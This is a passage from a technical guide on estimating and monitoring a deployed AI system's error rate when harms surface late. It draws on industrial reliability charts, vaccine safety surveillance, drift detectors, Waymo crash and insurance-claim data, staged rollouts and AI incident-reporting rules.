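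Separate thresholds are poor at detecting small, persistent increases. At an error rate of 3%, the expected counts would be 30, 45, 45, 36, 30 and 24, close to the alarm levels or below them. Dong and colleagues also warn that many separate charts produce false alarms and that small groups are hard to monitor reliably, so they combine products from different production periods. An AI operator can safely combine cohorts from one version, but combining cohorts from different versions would hide the change the operator is looking for.

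A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart picks up small increases by adding them together. Yashchin (2010), in *Computational and Monte-Carlo Aspects of Systems for Monitoring Reliability Data*, describes one that IBM used for its personal computers:

*S*(*i*) = max(0, *γ* × *S*(*i* − 1) + *w*(*i*) × (*X*(*i*) − *k*))

*X*(*i*) is the failure rate of products from date *i*, and *w*(*i*) is their total time in use. The reference value *k* is about halfway between an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one. Rates above *k* raise the sum and rates below it lower the sum, though never below zero. Setting *γ* slightly below 1 gradually reduces the effect of old excesses on the sum.

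The usual formulas for a control chart's threshold assume that points stay fixed once plotted. They do not apply here because every old point keeps moving as more products fail. IBM recalculated the whole chart each week and simulated about 2,000 histories with an acceptable failure rate. It then chose a threshold that fewer than 1% of them typically crossed. Such a system could have to run 100,000 charts.

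Yashchin found that the threshold rises as the history grows, which makes the chart less sensitive to the newest products. IBM added two tests that concentrate on recent data, but only for parts still in production, because the company could still stop shipping those. An AI operator has the same reason to watch its current version more closely than retired ones.

An operator can improve detection further if it knows what a fault would look like. In Warranty Week's *Warranty Webinar* (2005), Meeker compared the task to finding an aircraft by radar, and said that a known signature makes the search more sensitive and keeps false alarms down. Suppose a new type of fraud affects only gift cards, which normally account for 2 of the 20 harms expected in the first month. Twelve extra harms would raise the total to 32, just below the alarm level, but would raise gift-card harms from 2 to 14. The operator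 has to choose such groups in advance or set a threshold that accounts for every group it examined.

### Alarms from incomplete vaccine data

Health agencies have developed the most thorough methods for raising alarms before the data are complete. According to the review *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, the US Vaccine Safety Datalink has run repeated safety checks in near real time since 2005. Speed matters most for influenza vaccines, because most people who get them do so within the same few months, and a later warning would come too late to protect them that season.

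Yih (2013), in *Developing Methods for Timely and Frequent Data Accrual in Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, works through an example. Past data imply that 10 people in a vaccinated group would have a certain illness within six weeks, even if the vaccine were harmless. After two weeks, only a third of that period has passed, so the expected number is 3.3. Many records are also still on their way. A quarter of the cases should appear in hospital admissions, of which 5% have arrived, and the rest in emergency visits, of which 60% have arrived:

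3.3 × (25% × 5% + 75% × 60%) = 1.5

Five cases are more than three times the 1.5 that analysts should have seen by then, so comparing them with 10 would be falsely reassuring. *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data* (Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2011) describes the use of both adjustments during the 2009/2010 influenza season. It also describes a method that compares a risk period after the injection with a comparison period within the vaccinated group, using only weeks that have passed for both periods.

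The records can also change between checks. In a pilot that Yih reports, three seizure cases in one data supplier's early file were missing from the next file five months later. Yih recommends freezing the data and results from earlier checks so that later edits do not alter a test already carried out. IBM instead recalculated everything and adjusted the threshold to match. Either approach can work, but an operator that rewrites its old counts while keeping a threshold designed for frozen ones no longer knows its false-alarm rate.

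New York City's health department handled late reports more simply, as described in *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection, New York City*. It checked each four-week period for disease clusters, then rechecked it over the following weeks as more reports arrived. This method doesn't require an estimate of the delay, but the alarm comes later, and the repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm.

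#### The standard test and an objection to it

Vaccine analysts commonly use the *maximised sequential probability ratio test* (MaxSPRT). Instead of assuming that the rate has doubled, it uses whichever increase fits the data best. When the count *c* exceeds the expected number *μ*, the test statistic is

*c* × log(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

Software calculates the threshold from the planned length of the monitoring. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that each check uses up part of a fixed false-alarm probability, according to how much of the planned information has arrived. If an operator plans to monitor until the expected number of harms reaches 60, the simplest rule would use up a quarter of a 5% false-alarm probability by the time that number reaches 15.

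The health-data research network OHDSI argues in 2024 slides that MaxSPRT requires a fixed plan and produces too many false positives on observational data. It proposes updating the probability that the vaccine raises the risk, and triggering an alarm when that probability passes a level such as 95%. Managers may find that probability easier to understand. But it depends on a prior, and a 95% threshold does not by itself limit false alarms to 5%, so an operator would still need to test the method on periods when nothing changed.

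#### A test on 43 million people

*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied MaxSPRT to the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. The analysis was retrospective, but for each month it used only the claims that had reached the database by the end of that month. The test signalled a higher risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, on 30 September 2021. By then, 11 people aged 18 to 39 had developed it after a first mRNA dose, compared with about 1.6 expected. The Korean authority announced a causal link on 14 March 2022, more than five months after the signal.

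The test found no signal for heart attacks, which later studies have not definitively linked to the vaccines. It also found none for a bowel condition that Jeong and colleagues had included as a *negative control*, an outcome that the vaccines should not affect. But two of the signals for severe allergic reactions disappeared when the researchers allowed for monthly changes in the usual rate. They also tested many combinations of age, vaccine type and dose without adjusting for how many they tested.

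### Why standard drift detectors fail on provisional labels

Many monitoring tools include a *drift detector*, software that searches a stream of labels for changes in the rate. ADWIN, a widely used one, compares the older and newer parts of a window of past data. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part.

Yin and colleagues proved that with provisional labels and enough data, ADWIN and similar rules end up using only the youngest cohort, even if the true error rate never changes. Suppose the true rate is a steady 2%, but the second-newest monthly cohort shows 0.5% and the newest shows 0.2%, because the older one has had an extra month for harms to surface. With 1,000 decisions in each cohort, the gap is 5 harms against 2 and could be due to chance, but with 100,000 it is 500 against 200, which is too large for chance to explain. The detector correctly finds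 a difference, but the difference is due to the cohorts' ages. It discards the older cohort and keeps the one with the least complete labels, so it estimates the error rate at 0.2%, which is 90% too low.

Like the rules for pooling cohorts described earlier, ADWIN gets worse as the data grow, because more data make the difference in age between cohorts easier to detect. On mortgages, its typical error rose from 84% with 10,000 loans a year to 90% with 200,000. The remedy for both is to divide each cohort's rate by its maturity before the comparison.

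Yin and colleagues also counted ADWIN's "rate fell" alarms and checked them against those it raised on the true outcomes. The corrected labels in this table use chain-ladder maturities.

| Data | Alarms on true outcomes | False alarms, provisional labels | False alarms, corrected labels | True alarms missed, provisional labels | True alarms missed, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 89 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
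| Small-business loans | 98 | 100 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Civil cases | 44 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A false "rate fell" alarm is dangerous because managers may conclude that the system has improved. Correction removed most of these alarms but made ADWIN miss some real falls. On mortgages, two more elaborate corrections reduced false alarms to 2 and 4 but raised missed alarms to 15 and 16, so the total of false and missed alarms was slightly higher than without correction. In the replication on small-business loans and civil cases, every correction tested reduced this total by at least 77%. These counts use a lenient rule that lets several alarms match the same true one. With strict one-to-one matching, the chain ladder reduced the mortgage total only from 33 to 29.

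How quickly a rise is detected matters more to an operator worried about deterioration. Yin and colleagues tested this with another detector, Page-Hinkley, on the increase in mortgage defaults between 2005 and 2008. With the true outcomes, it would have detected the increase by September 2006. With chain-ladder labels, it did so in December 2007, and with provisional labels in December 2008, after the financial crisis had begun. The more elaborate corrections led to detection no sooner than provisional labels did.

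### Finding out what caused the alarm

An alarm shows that the operator has seen more harms than expected. The system may have become worse, customers may be reporting harms sooner, a news story may have prompted a burst of claims, or the economy may have changed.

The easiest check is to read the cases. In monitoring of vaccines against the respiratory virus RSV, the first analysis triggered an alarm for a blood-clotting disorder called ITP (Marshfield Clinic Research Institute, 2024). Reviewers then read the charts of 19 patients and found that 15 either did not have a new case or had the disorder before vaccination. The operator of an AI system can likewise check whether the reports behind an alarm are duplicates, mistakes or complaints about an older decision.

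The next step is to find which cohorts have the excess. In the running example, the new version makes its first decisions in month four. Suppose that either the new version has twice the old version's error rate, or a news story that month doubles the number of reports about all decisions.

| Month of approval | New reports expected in month four | If the new version is twice as harmful | If publicity doubles all reports |
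|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old version) | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 2 (old version) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 (old version) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 (new version) | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The new version has 40 reports either way, so the difference is visible only in the older cohorts. Yashchin recommends sorting the same failures by different dates for this reason. A fault at the component supplier shows up when failures are sorted by manufacture date, a fault at the assembly plant by shipping date, and a faulty operating-system update by calendar date. An AI operator can sort harms by model version, decision date and harm date. After an alarm, a method by Li, Wang and colleagues also estimates when the problem most likely began. If the excess began two weeks before the new version went live, the new version did not start it.

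#### Faster reporting

If only the new version's customers get an easier complaint form, their reports can at first look just like those caused by a worse model. The second month's reports may show which explanation is right. Suppose the operator normally expects 30 reports that month. If the form only brought 20 of them forward, 10 will arrive, but if the error rate has doubled, about 60 will. If reporting stays faster for longer, the operator has to compare when each harm occurred with when it was reported.

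Better records can also make a newer system look worse. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its methods on old data, the older whole-cell whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its newer replacement, the opposite of what researchers expected from earlier trials. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to a strong rise in recorded seizures over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. Jeong and colleagues found that Korean claims reached the database faster during the pandemic than before it, and used the pandemic timing to avoid false signals.

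Auditing a random sample of decisions does not depend on anyone reporting harm. If the share of wrong decisions has risen from 2% to 4%, auditing about 1,150 decisions from each version gives an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

#### Publicity

A burst of reports caused by publicity usually includes many harms that happened before the news story, and a dip may follow because people reported earlier than they would have. Investigators may also confirm a smaller share of the reports. But publicity can uncover real harms that nobody would otherwise have reported, so the operator should not simply delete the reports in the burst.

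The Korean myocarditis signal shows how hard it can be to separate a change in how doctors record diagnoses from a real effect. Foreign reports had warned about myocarditis before most young Koreans were vaccinated. The link with vaccination was real, but Jeong and colleagues say that doctors may therefore have recorded similar illnesses as myocarditis, which would exaggerate the increase. They recommend checking diagnoses against laboratory results or medical records.

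A negative control can also help show whether a system has become worse. A bank could track complaints about late statements, which its fraud model cannot affect but which come through the same call centre as fraud reports. If both double in the same week, more people are probably contacting the bank for a reason unrelated to the model.

#### Outside conditions

A recession also raises harm in the old version's cohorts, but the harms themselves are recent and the increase lasts. Yin and colleagues show that analysts can estimate the effect of such a shock if it hits some groups harder than others. Yin and colleagues compare loans of the same cohort and age in different states, so anything the states share cancels out, including the model version. If defaults rose only where unemployment rose, the economy is the more likely cause. The method fails when a shock hits every group equally, because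 the shock then looks the same as a change in the cohorts.

The applicants may also have changed, which a rise in the average predicted risk would suggest.

The clearest evidence comes from running both versions at once on randomly assigned cases, since publicity, recessions and changes in applicants then affect both equally. If each version makes 5,000 decisions a month, the operator would expect 10 known harms from the old version and 20 from the new one after one month, which is a barely significant difference, but 35 and 70 after two. Keeping the old version for only a tenth of cases exposes fewer people to the worse version only if that is the old one. It also makes the comparison take longer, because the old version would produce just two known harms in the first month.

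## Reporting an unfinished error rate and acting on it

Managers have to decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw a new version before most of its harms have been seen. The report they use should separate the harms already seen from those the operator forecasts, and include enough detail for someone to check the forecast a year later.

### A filled-in report

The two tables below report on the running example, in which an update doubles the error rate after the third month. The dates, the type of harm and the refusals are invented.

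| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful decision | An approval that investigators later confirm as identity fraud |
| Horizon | 12 months after approval |
| Snapshot date | 30 June 2026 |
| Versions | A until 31 March, B from 1 April |
| Source of the maturities | Approvals made by staff in 2024, all followed for 12 months |
| Outcomes never seen | 2,500 refusals a month (20% of applications), and about one fraud in ten among approvals, according to a customer survey |
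| Corrections | March count reduced from 106 to 104 after staff found two duplicates |
| Action | Version B cut to 1,000 approvals a month from 1 July; the head of credit reviews this on 31 July |

Each cohort has 10,000 approvals.

| Approved in | Version | Maturity | Harms seen | Harms estimated by 12 months | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 70% | 140 | 200 | 2.0% | 1.8–2.3% |
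| February | A | 62% | 124 | 200 | 2.0% | 1.7–2.3% |
| March | A | 52% | 104 | 200 | 2.0% | 1.6–2.5% |
| April | B | 40% | 160 | 400 | 4.0% | 3.2–5.0% |
| May | B | 25% | 100 | 400 | 4.0% | 2.8–5.6% |
| June | B | 10% | 40 | 400 | 4.0% | 2.3–7.1% |

The estimates for April, May and June are the same, but 360 of June's 400 harms are forecast, compared with 240 of April's. Managers should therefore give the April estimate more weight.

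The interval has to cover two kinds of error. The number of harms seen so far varies by chance, and harms may surface faster or slower than they did in older cohorts. A simple way to combine them is

relative error = √((1 − maturity)/harms seen + *t*²)

where *t* is how much the maturity at that age has typically varied between past cohorts, beyond what chance explains. The example assumes 4% at six months, rising to 25% at one month. For June, the relative error is √(0.9/40 + 0.25²), or 0.29. Multiplying and dividing the estimate by exp(1.96 × 0.29) gives an interval from 2.3% to 7.1%. An analyst who considered only chance would report 3.0% to 5.4%. If harms come in clusters, the chance part has to be larger too.

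These intervals do not account for outcomes that nobody will ever see. The estimates count only frauds that somebody eventually reports, so if one in ten goes unreported, the true rate for version B is about 4.4%. Refused applications provide no information about errors among approvals, but a reader who wants the total error rate needs to know that a fifth of applications were refused and so have no outcome.

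#### How Waymo reports its crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes some of these entries for its crashes. Its release notes list the publication date, the last month of data and the date of the federal file used for each update, with links to the old versions (Waymo, 2025). One release corrected eight crashes with reported injuries that had been marked as having none. Another corrected three crashes that had been given the date Waymo received notice instead of the date of the crash, which would make reporting look faster than it was.

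The notes also explain a change in the reporting rules. Since June 2025, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report a crash with no injuries and damage of $1,000 or less only if it involved a single vehicle or the driverless car struck something. No human crash data follow that rule, so Waymo decided to stop comparing its rate for all crashes with a human one. Without such a note, readers could mistake the drop in reports for better driving.

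Some of the crash outcomes Waymo publishes are provisional. Waymo counts a serious injury only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. Over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to about 90%, so the percentage should be reported with the number of unknown cases.

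Waymo also combines data from all its software versions, because splitting the miles would make each comparison less precise. The combined data can show how the service has done overall, but it could hide a bad release. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats every software release as a change in the risk that an insurer covers. Outsiders can do little to measure those changes, because about 99% of the 648 Waymo crashes in Jang's public data have the same version label.

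### Two injury claims where 26 were expected

Insurance claims take longer to appear than crash reports, so they are a harder test. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) announced a comparison of liability claims, which people make against the party they hold responsible for a crash. Waymo's partner was Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. The comparison covered 25.3 million driverless miles up to July 2024 and used the claims as they stood in November 2024.

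| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Both injury claims against Waymo were still open. The figures for human drivers came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, in older years for which most claims had already arrived. Some of the gap between Waymo and human drivers could therefore exist only because Waymo's claims had less time to arrive.

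The newest miles were less than four months old at the valuation, and a large share of the rest was recent too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, puts Waymo's driverless total at about 50 million miles by the end of 2024, so the total had doubled in the five months after July. If it had also doubled in the previous five months, Waymo drove half of the 25.3 million miles between March and July.

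#### How late would the claims have to be?

With two claims seen and 26 expected, Waymo's eventual total would match the expected number if only 2/26, or about 8%, of its claims had surfaced. But two is a small count, and its 95% interval reaches up to 7.2. At that upper end, the total would match if about 28% had surfaced.

| Share of claims surfaced | Estimated injury claims | Upper end of the interval | Estimated reduction | Reduction at the upper end |
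|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 7 | 92% | 72% |
| 50% | 4 | 14 | 85% | 44% |
| 28% | 7 | 26 | 73% | About 0% |
| 8% | 25 | 90 | 4% | None |

A version of the earlier growth formula shows what delay each share would require. If mileage grows at rate *r*, the valuation comes *L* months after the last mile, and delays are exponential with mean *m*, then

share surfaced = 1 − exp(−*L*/*m*) × *rm*/(1 + *rm*)

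With a doubling time of five months and *L* = 3, a mean delay of one year gives a share of 51%. A share of 28% would require a mean delay of about 29 months, and a share of 8% would require more than ten years. An average of ten years is not credible, even though injury claims can arrive late, especially when the injury seemed minor at first. An average of 29 months seems unlikely, but the published totals do not rule it out.

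The main reason to expect few late claims is that the cars record their own collisions, so Waymo and its insurer can start work on a case before the other driver calls. Jang also expects claims to emerge faster from cars with so many sensors, but leaves the model for measuring this to future work. The sensors shorten only part of the delay, because they don't affect how soon an injured person decides to claim.

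Waymo's crash log provides another check, because a claim can only follow a crash. At the current rate of 0.67 crashes with reported injuries per million miles, 25.3 million miles would produce about 17 such crashes. Even if each led to one injury claim against Waymo, the total would still be below 26. The total could be higher, because the crash rate may have been higher in the early years, one crash can produce several claims, and someone who reported no injury at the scene can claim for one later. Still, given the log, it is hard to believe that 24 more claims were still to come.

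Fewer late claims would be needed to erase the difference between Waymo and newer cars. Compared with models from 2018 to 2021, the reduction in injury claims was 90%, which implies about 20 expected claims. The difference would disappear if only 10% of Waymo's claims had surfaced, or 36% at the upper end of the interval. Late claims are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in either comparison, but they could easily lower the 92% reduction to 85%.

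#### What has appeared since

The simplest follow-up would be to revalue the claims from the same 25.3 million miles. Those miles were driven more than two years ago, so most of the missing claims should have arrived, and the two open ones may have closed. No such update seems to have been published. Waymo's page with data to June 2026 still describes the claims study as under peer review, and the only work on insurance claims cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), published in October, is from 2024. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that in July the insurers' association NAMIC said its members still needed credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses.

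Crash data have provided better evidence in the meantime. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) draws on reports that several companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of them involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

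Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places, and 81% below for crashes with injuries. By city, the results ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. In San Francisco, the rate was 35% lower. These results support the direction of the claims study's finding but cannot confirm its 92% figure, because crashes are far more common than claims. Jang puts the rates at about 5.4 reported crashes and 0.43 liability claims per million miles.

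IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The other companies must report their crashes but not how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't tell whether ten crashes is a good or bad record. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current system of data collection is not good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless cars become common.

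### Letting the delay set the pace of a rollout

The longer harms take to surface, the more bad decisions a faulty version makes before anyone knows. For a version that is worse than the old one,

extra harmful decisions = decisions a month × excess error rate × months until the alarm

In the running example, the update raises the error rate by two percentage points. At 10,000 decisions a month, the alarm typically comes after one month, by which time the update has caused 10,000 × 2% × 1 = 200 extra harmful decisions. At 1,000 decisions a month, the alarm typically takes three months, and the update causes 60. The table uses the sequential test from the previous section and assumes that harms surface evenly after the sixth month.

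| Decisions a month | Typical months until the alarm | Extra harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 60 |
| 100 | 8 | 16 |

Limiting an update to a tenth of decisions cuts the harm it can cause by less than nine-tenths, because measuring its error rate takes longer with fewer decisions. It also delays the benefit if the new version is better. If an update would halve the old error rate of 2%, limiting it to 1,000 of 10,000 monthly decisions for three months allows 270 harms that a full release would have prevented. A manager therefore has to weigh the chance that the update is worse against the chance that it is better.

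The months in the formula should include the time the operator takes to respond. At 10,000 decisions a month, each further month of investigation allows another 200 harmful decisions, compared with 20 at the lower volume.

#### Staged release

Many operators would rather raise the volume in steps. Suppose an operator starts with 1,000 decisions and doubles the number each month. If the error rate has doubled, the alarm comes in the second month, after 3,000 decisions and 60 extra harms. With a steady 1,000 decisions a month, the alarm would come after the same number of extra harms, but a month later.

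Smaller faults cause more harm. If the update raises the error rate by half, to 3%, the doubling schedule reaches 15,000 decisions before the alarm in the fourth month, and those decisions cause 150 extra harms. At a steady 1,000 decisions a month, the alarm would not come until the fifth month, but there would be only 50 extra harms.

The operator can instead base each increase in volume on evidence. It might wait until about eight harms would have surfaced at the old error rate, by which point the sequential test typically detects a doubling. If it also wants to detect a 50% increase, it would wait until 28 would have surfaced. Under a fixed schedule of "two weeks at 10%", with 1,000 decisions a month, fewer than two would have surfaced, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that the rate hasn't risen.

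When harms take very long to surface, counting them cannot guide the rollout. If none appeared in the first year, a faulty version making 10,000 decisions a month would cause 2,400 extra harms before any outcome-based alarm was possible. An audit is much faster. It needs 1,150 decisions from the faulty version to detect a doubling, and those decisions cause about 23 extra harms, whatever the monthly volume. If the review then takes two weeks, the faulty version causes another 93 extra harms at 10,000 decisions a month, but only 9 at 1,000. This assumes that reviewers can recognise the harmful decisions from the file.

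#### Decisions that cannot be undone

A harmful decision does less harm if the operator can reverse it after the alarm. A shop can cancel a fraudulent order for a laptop that is still in the warehouse, but it can't recover a gift card that the thief has already spent. A lender can pay out a building loan in stages so that it can still withhold the later payments. When a wrongly stopped benefit payment leads to an eviction, the agency cannot undo the eviction.

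The operator can leave irreversible decisions with staff or the old version during the first stages. If 30% of the 1,000 monthly decisions are irreversible, the new version then handles 700 a month. If the alarm still comes in about the third month, the extra harm falls from 60 cases to 42, and the operator may be able to repair each of them.

However, the operator then learns nothing about the new version's results on irreversible decisions, which may be its hardest. The operator could fill part of this gap by running the new version on those cases without acting on its recommendations, and having reviewers compare them with the actual decisions. A short waiting period can also turn an irreversible decision into a reversible one. If a bank holds large transfers to new recipients for a day, some customers will notice a fraud before the money has gone.

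#### Keeping a comparison group

Keeping the old version for a random share of cases after the release preserves the side-by-side comparison described in the previous section. But if the update lowers the error rate from 2% to 1%, leaving 1,000 decisions a month with the old version causes about 10 avoidable harms a month.

Ideally the comparison continues until the first cohorts of both versions reach the horizon, since a new version may cause fewer early harms but more late ones. The operator can shrink the group kept on the old version once the main risk has passed, and should not keep that group at all if the old version has a known fault that endangers people.

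An alarm limits the harm only if somebody acts on it. In the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, the proposed tools often detect a problem, document it or enforce a rule, but rarely link these steps to a responsible person. Few of the studies tested their tools in realistic use. Before the release, an operator should decide at what alarm level to cut the volume of decisions, who has the authority to cut it and how quickly the old version can take over.

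### What the rules require

Some laws and official guidance deal with late harm by requiring an organisation to look for problems, and others by requiring it to report problems it has found.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act belongs to the first kind. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. The provider may get the data from the organisations that use the system. The article does not set a horizon or require an estimate of harms that have not yet appeared, so a plan based on raw error rates might appear to comply. The Act's rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

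In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, US bank regulators asked banks to compare a model's forecasts with actual outcomes. When a model forecasts so far ahead that this comparison takes years, they also asked for checks over shorter periods and for early-warning measures that start soon after the model goes into use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers of medical devices containing AI plan how to monitor performance after release.

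#### When the reporting clock starts

The rules of the second kind set deadlines, but the deadline runs from the moment somebody learns of the harm.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider, or in some cases the user organisation, becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
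| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| US medical device reporting | The manufacturer learns of information suggesting that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

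Under Article 73, the provider must report before the deadline once it has established that the system probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later, which suits cases that are still developing.

The two state laws cover developers of the most advanced AI models and incidents such as a loss of control that injures people, so they have little to do with ordinary lending or payment errors. Article 73 reaches further because a serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination by a credit model. For medical devices, and for some companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, it covers only such breaches.

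Suppose a credit model starts unlawfully refusing applicants in January, and the provider discovers the pattern in late November. A report in early December meets the 15-day limit, although the harm has continued for eleven months. Similarly, if software contributed to missing a breast cancer that appeared two years after the scan, a manufacturer that learned of this as soon as the cancer appeared could still report it on time.

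These deadlines therefore do little about harm that nobody has discovered, and they may discourage an operator from looking for it. A company that audits its decisions will trigger a reporting deadline more often than one that waits for complaints. Regulators who compare companies by the number of incidents reported could wrongly conclude that the more careful company is more dangerous.

An estimate probably can't start a reporting deadline either. In the example report, the operator knows of 300 harms from version B and estimates that another 900 will surface. The rules refer to an incident or to information about one, and a forecast of 900 unidentified cases is probably neither. But the operator can infer from the forecast that these people exist. It would still meet its deadlines if it waited for them to complain, but by searching the April to June approvals it may reach some of them before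 the harm grows.
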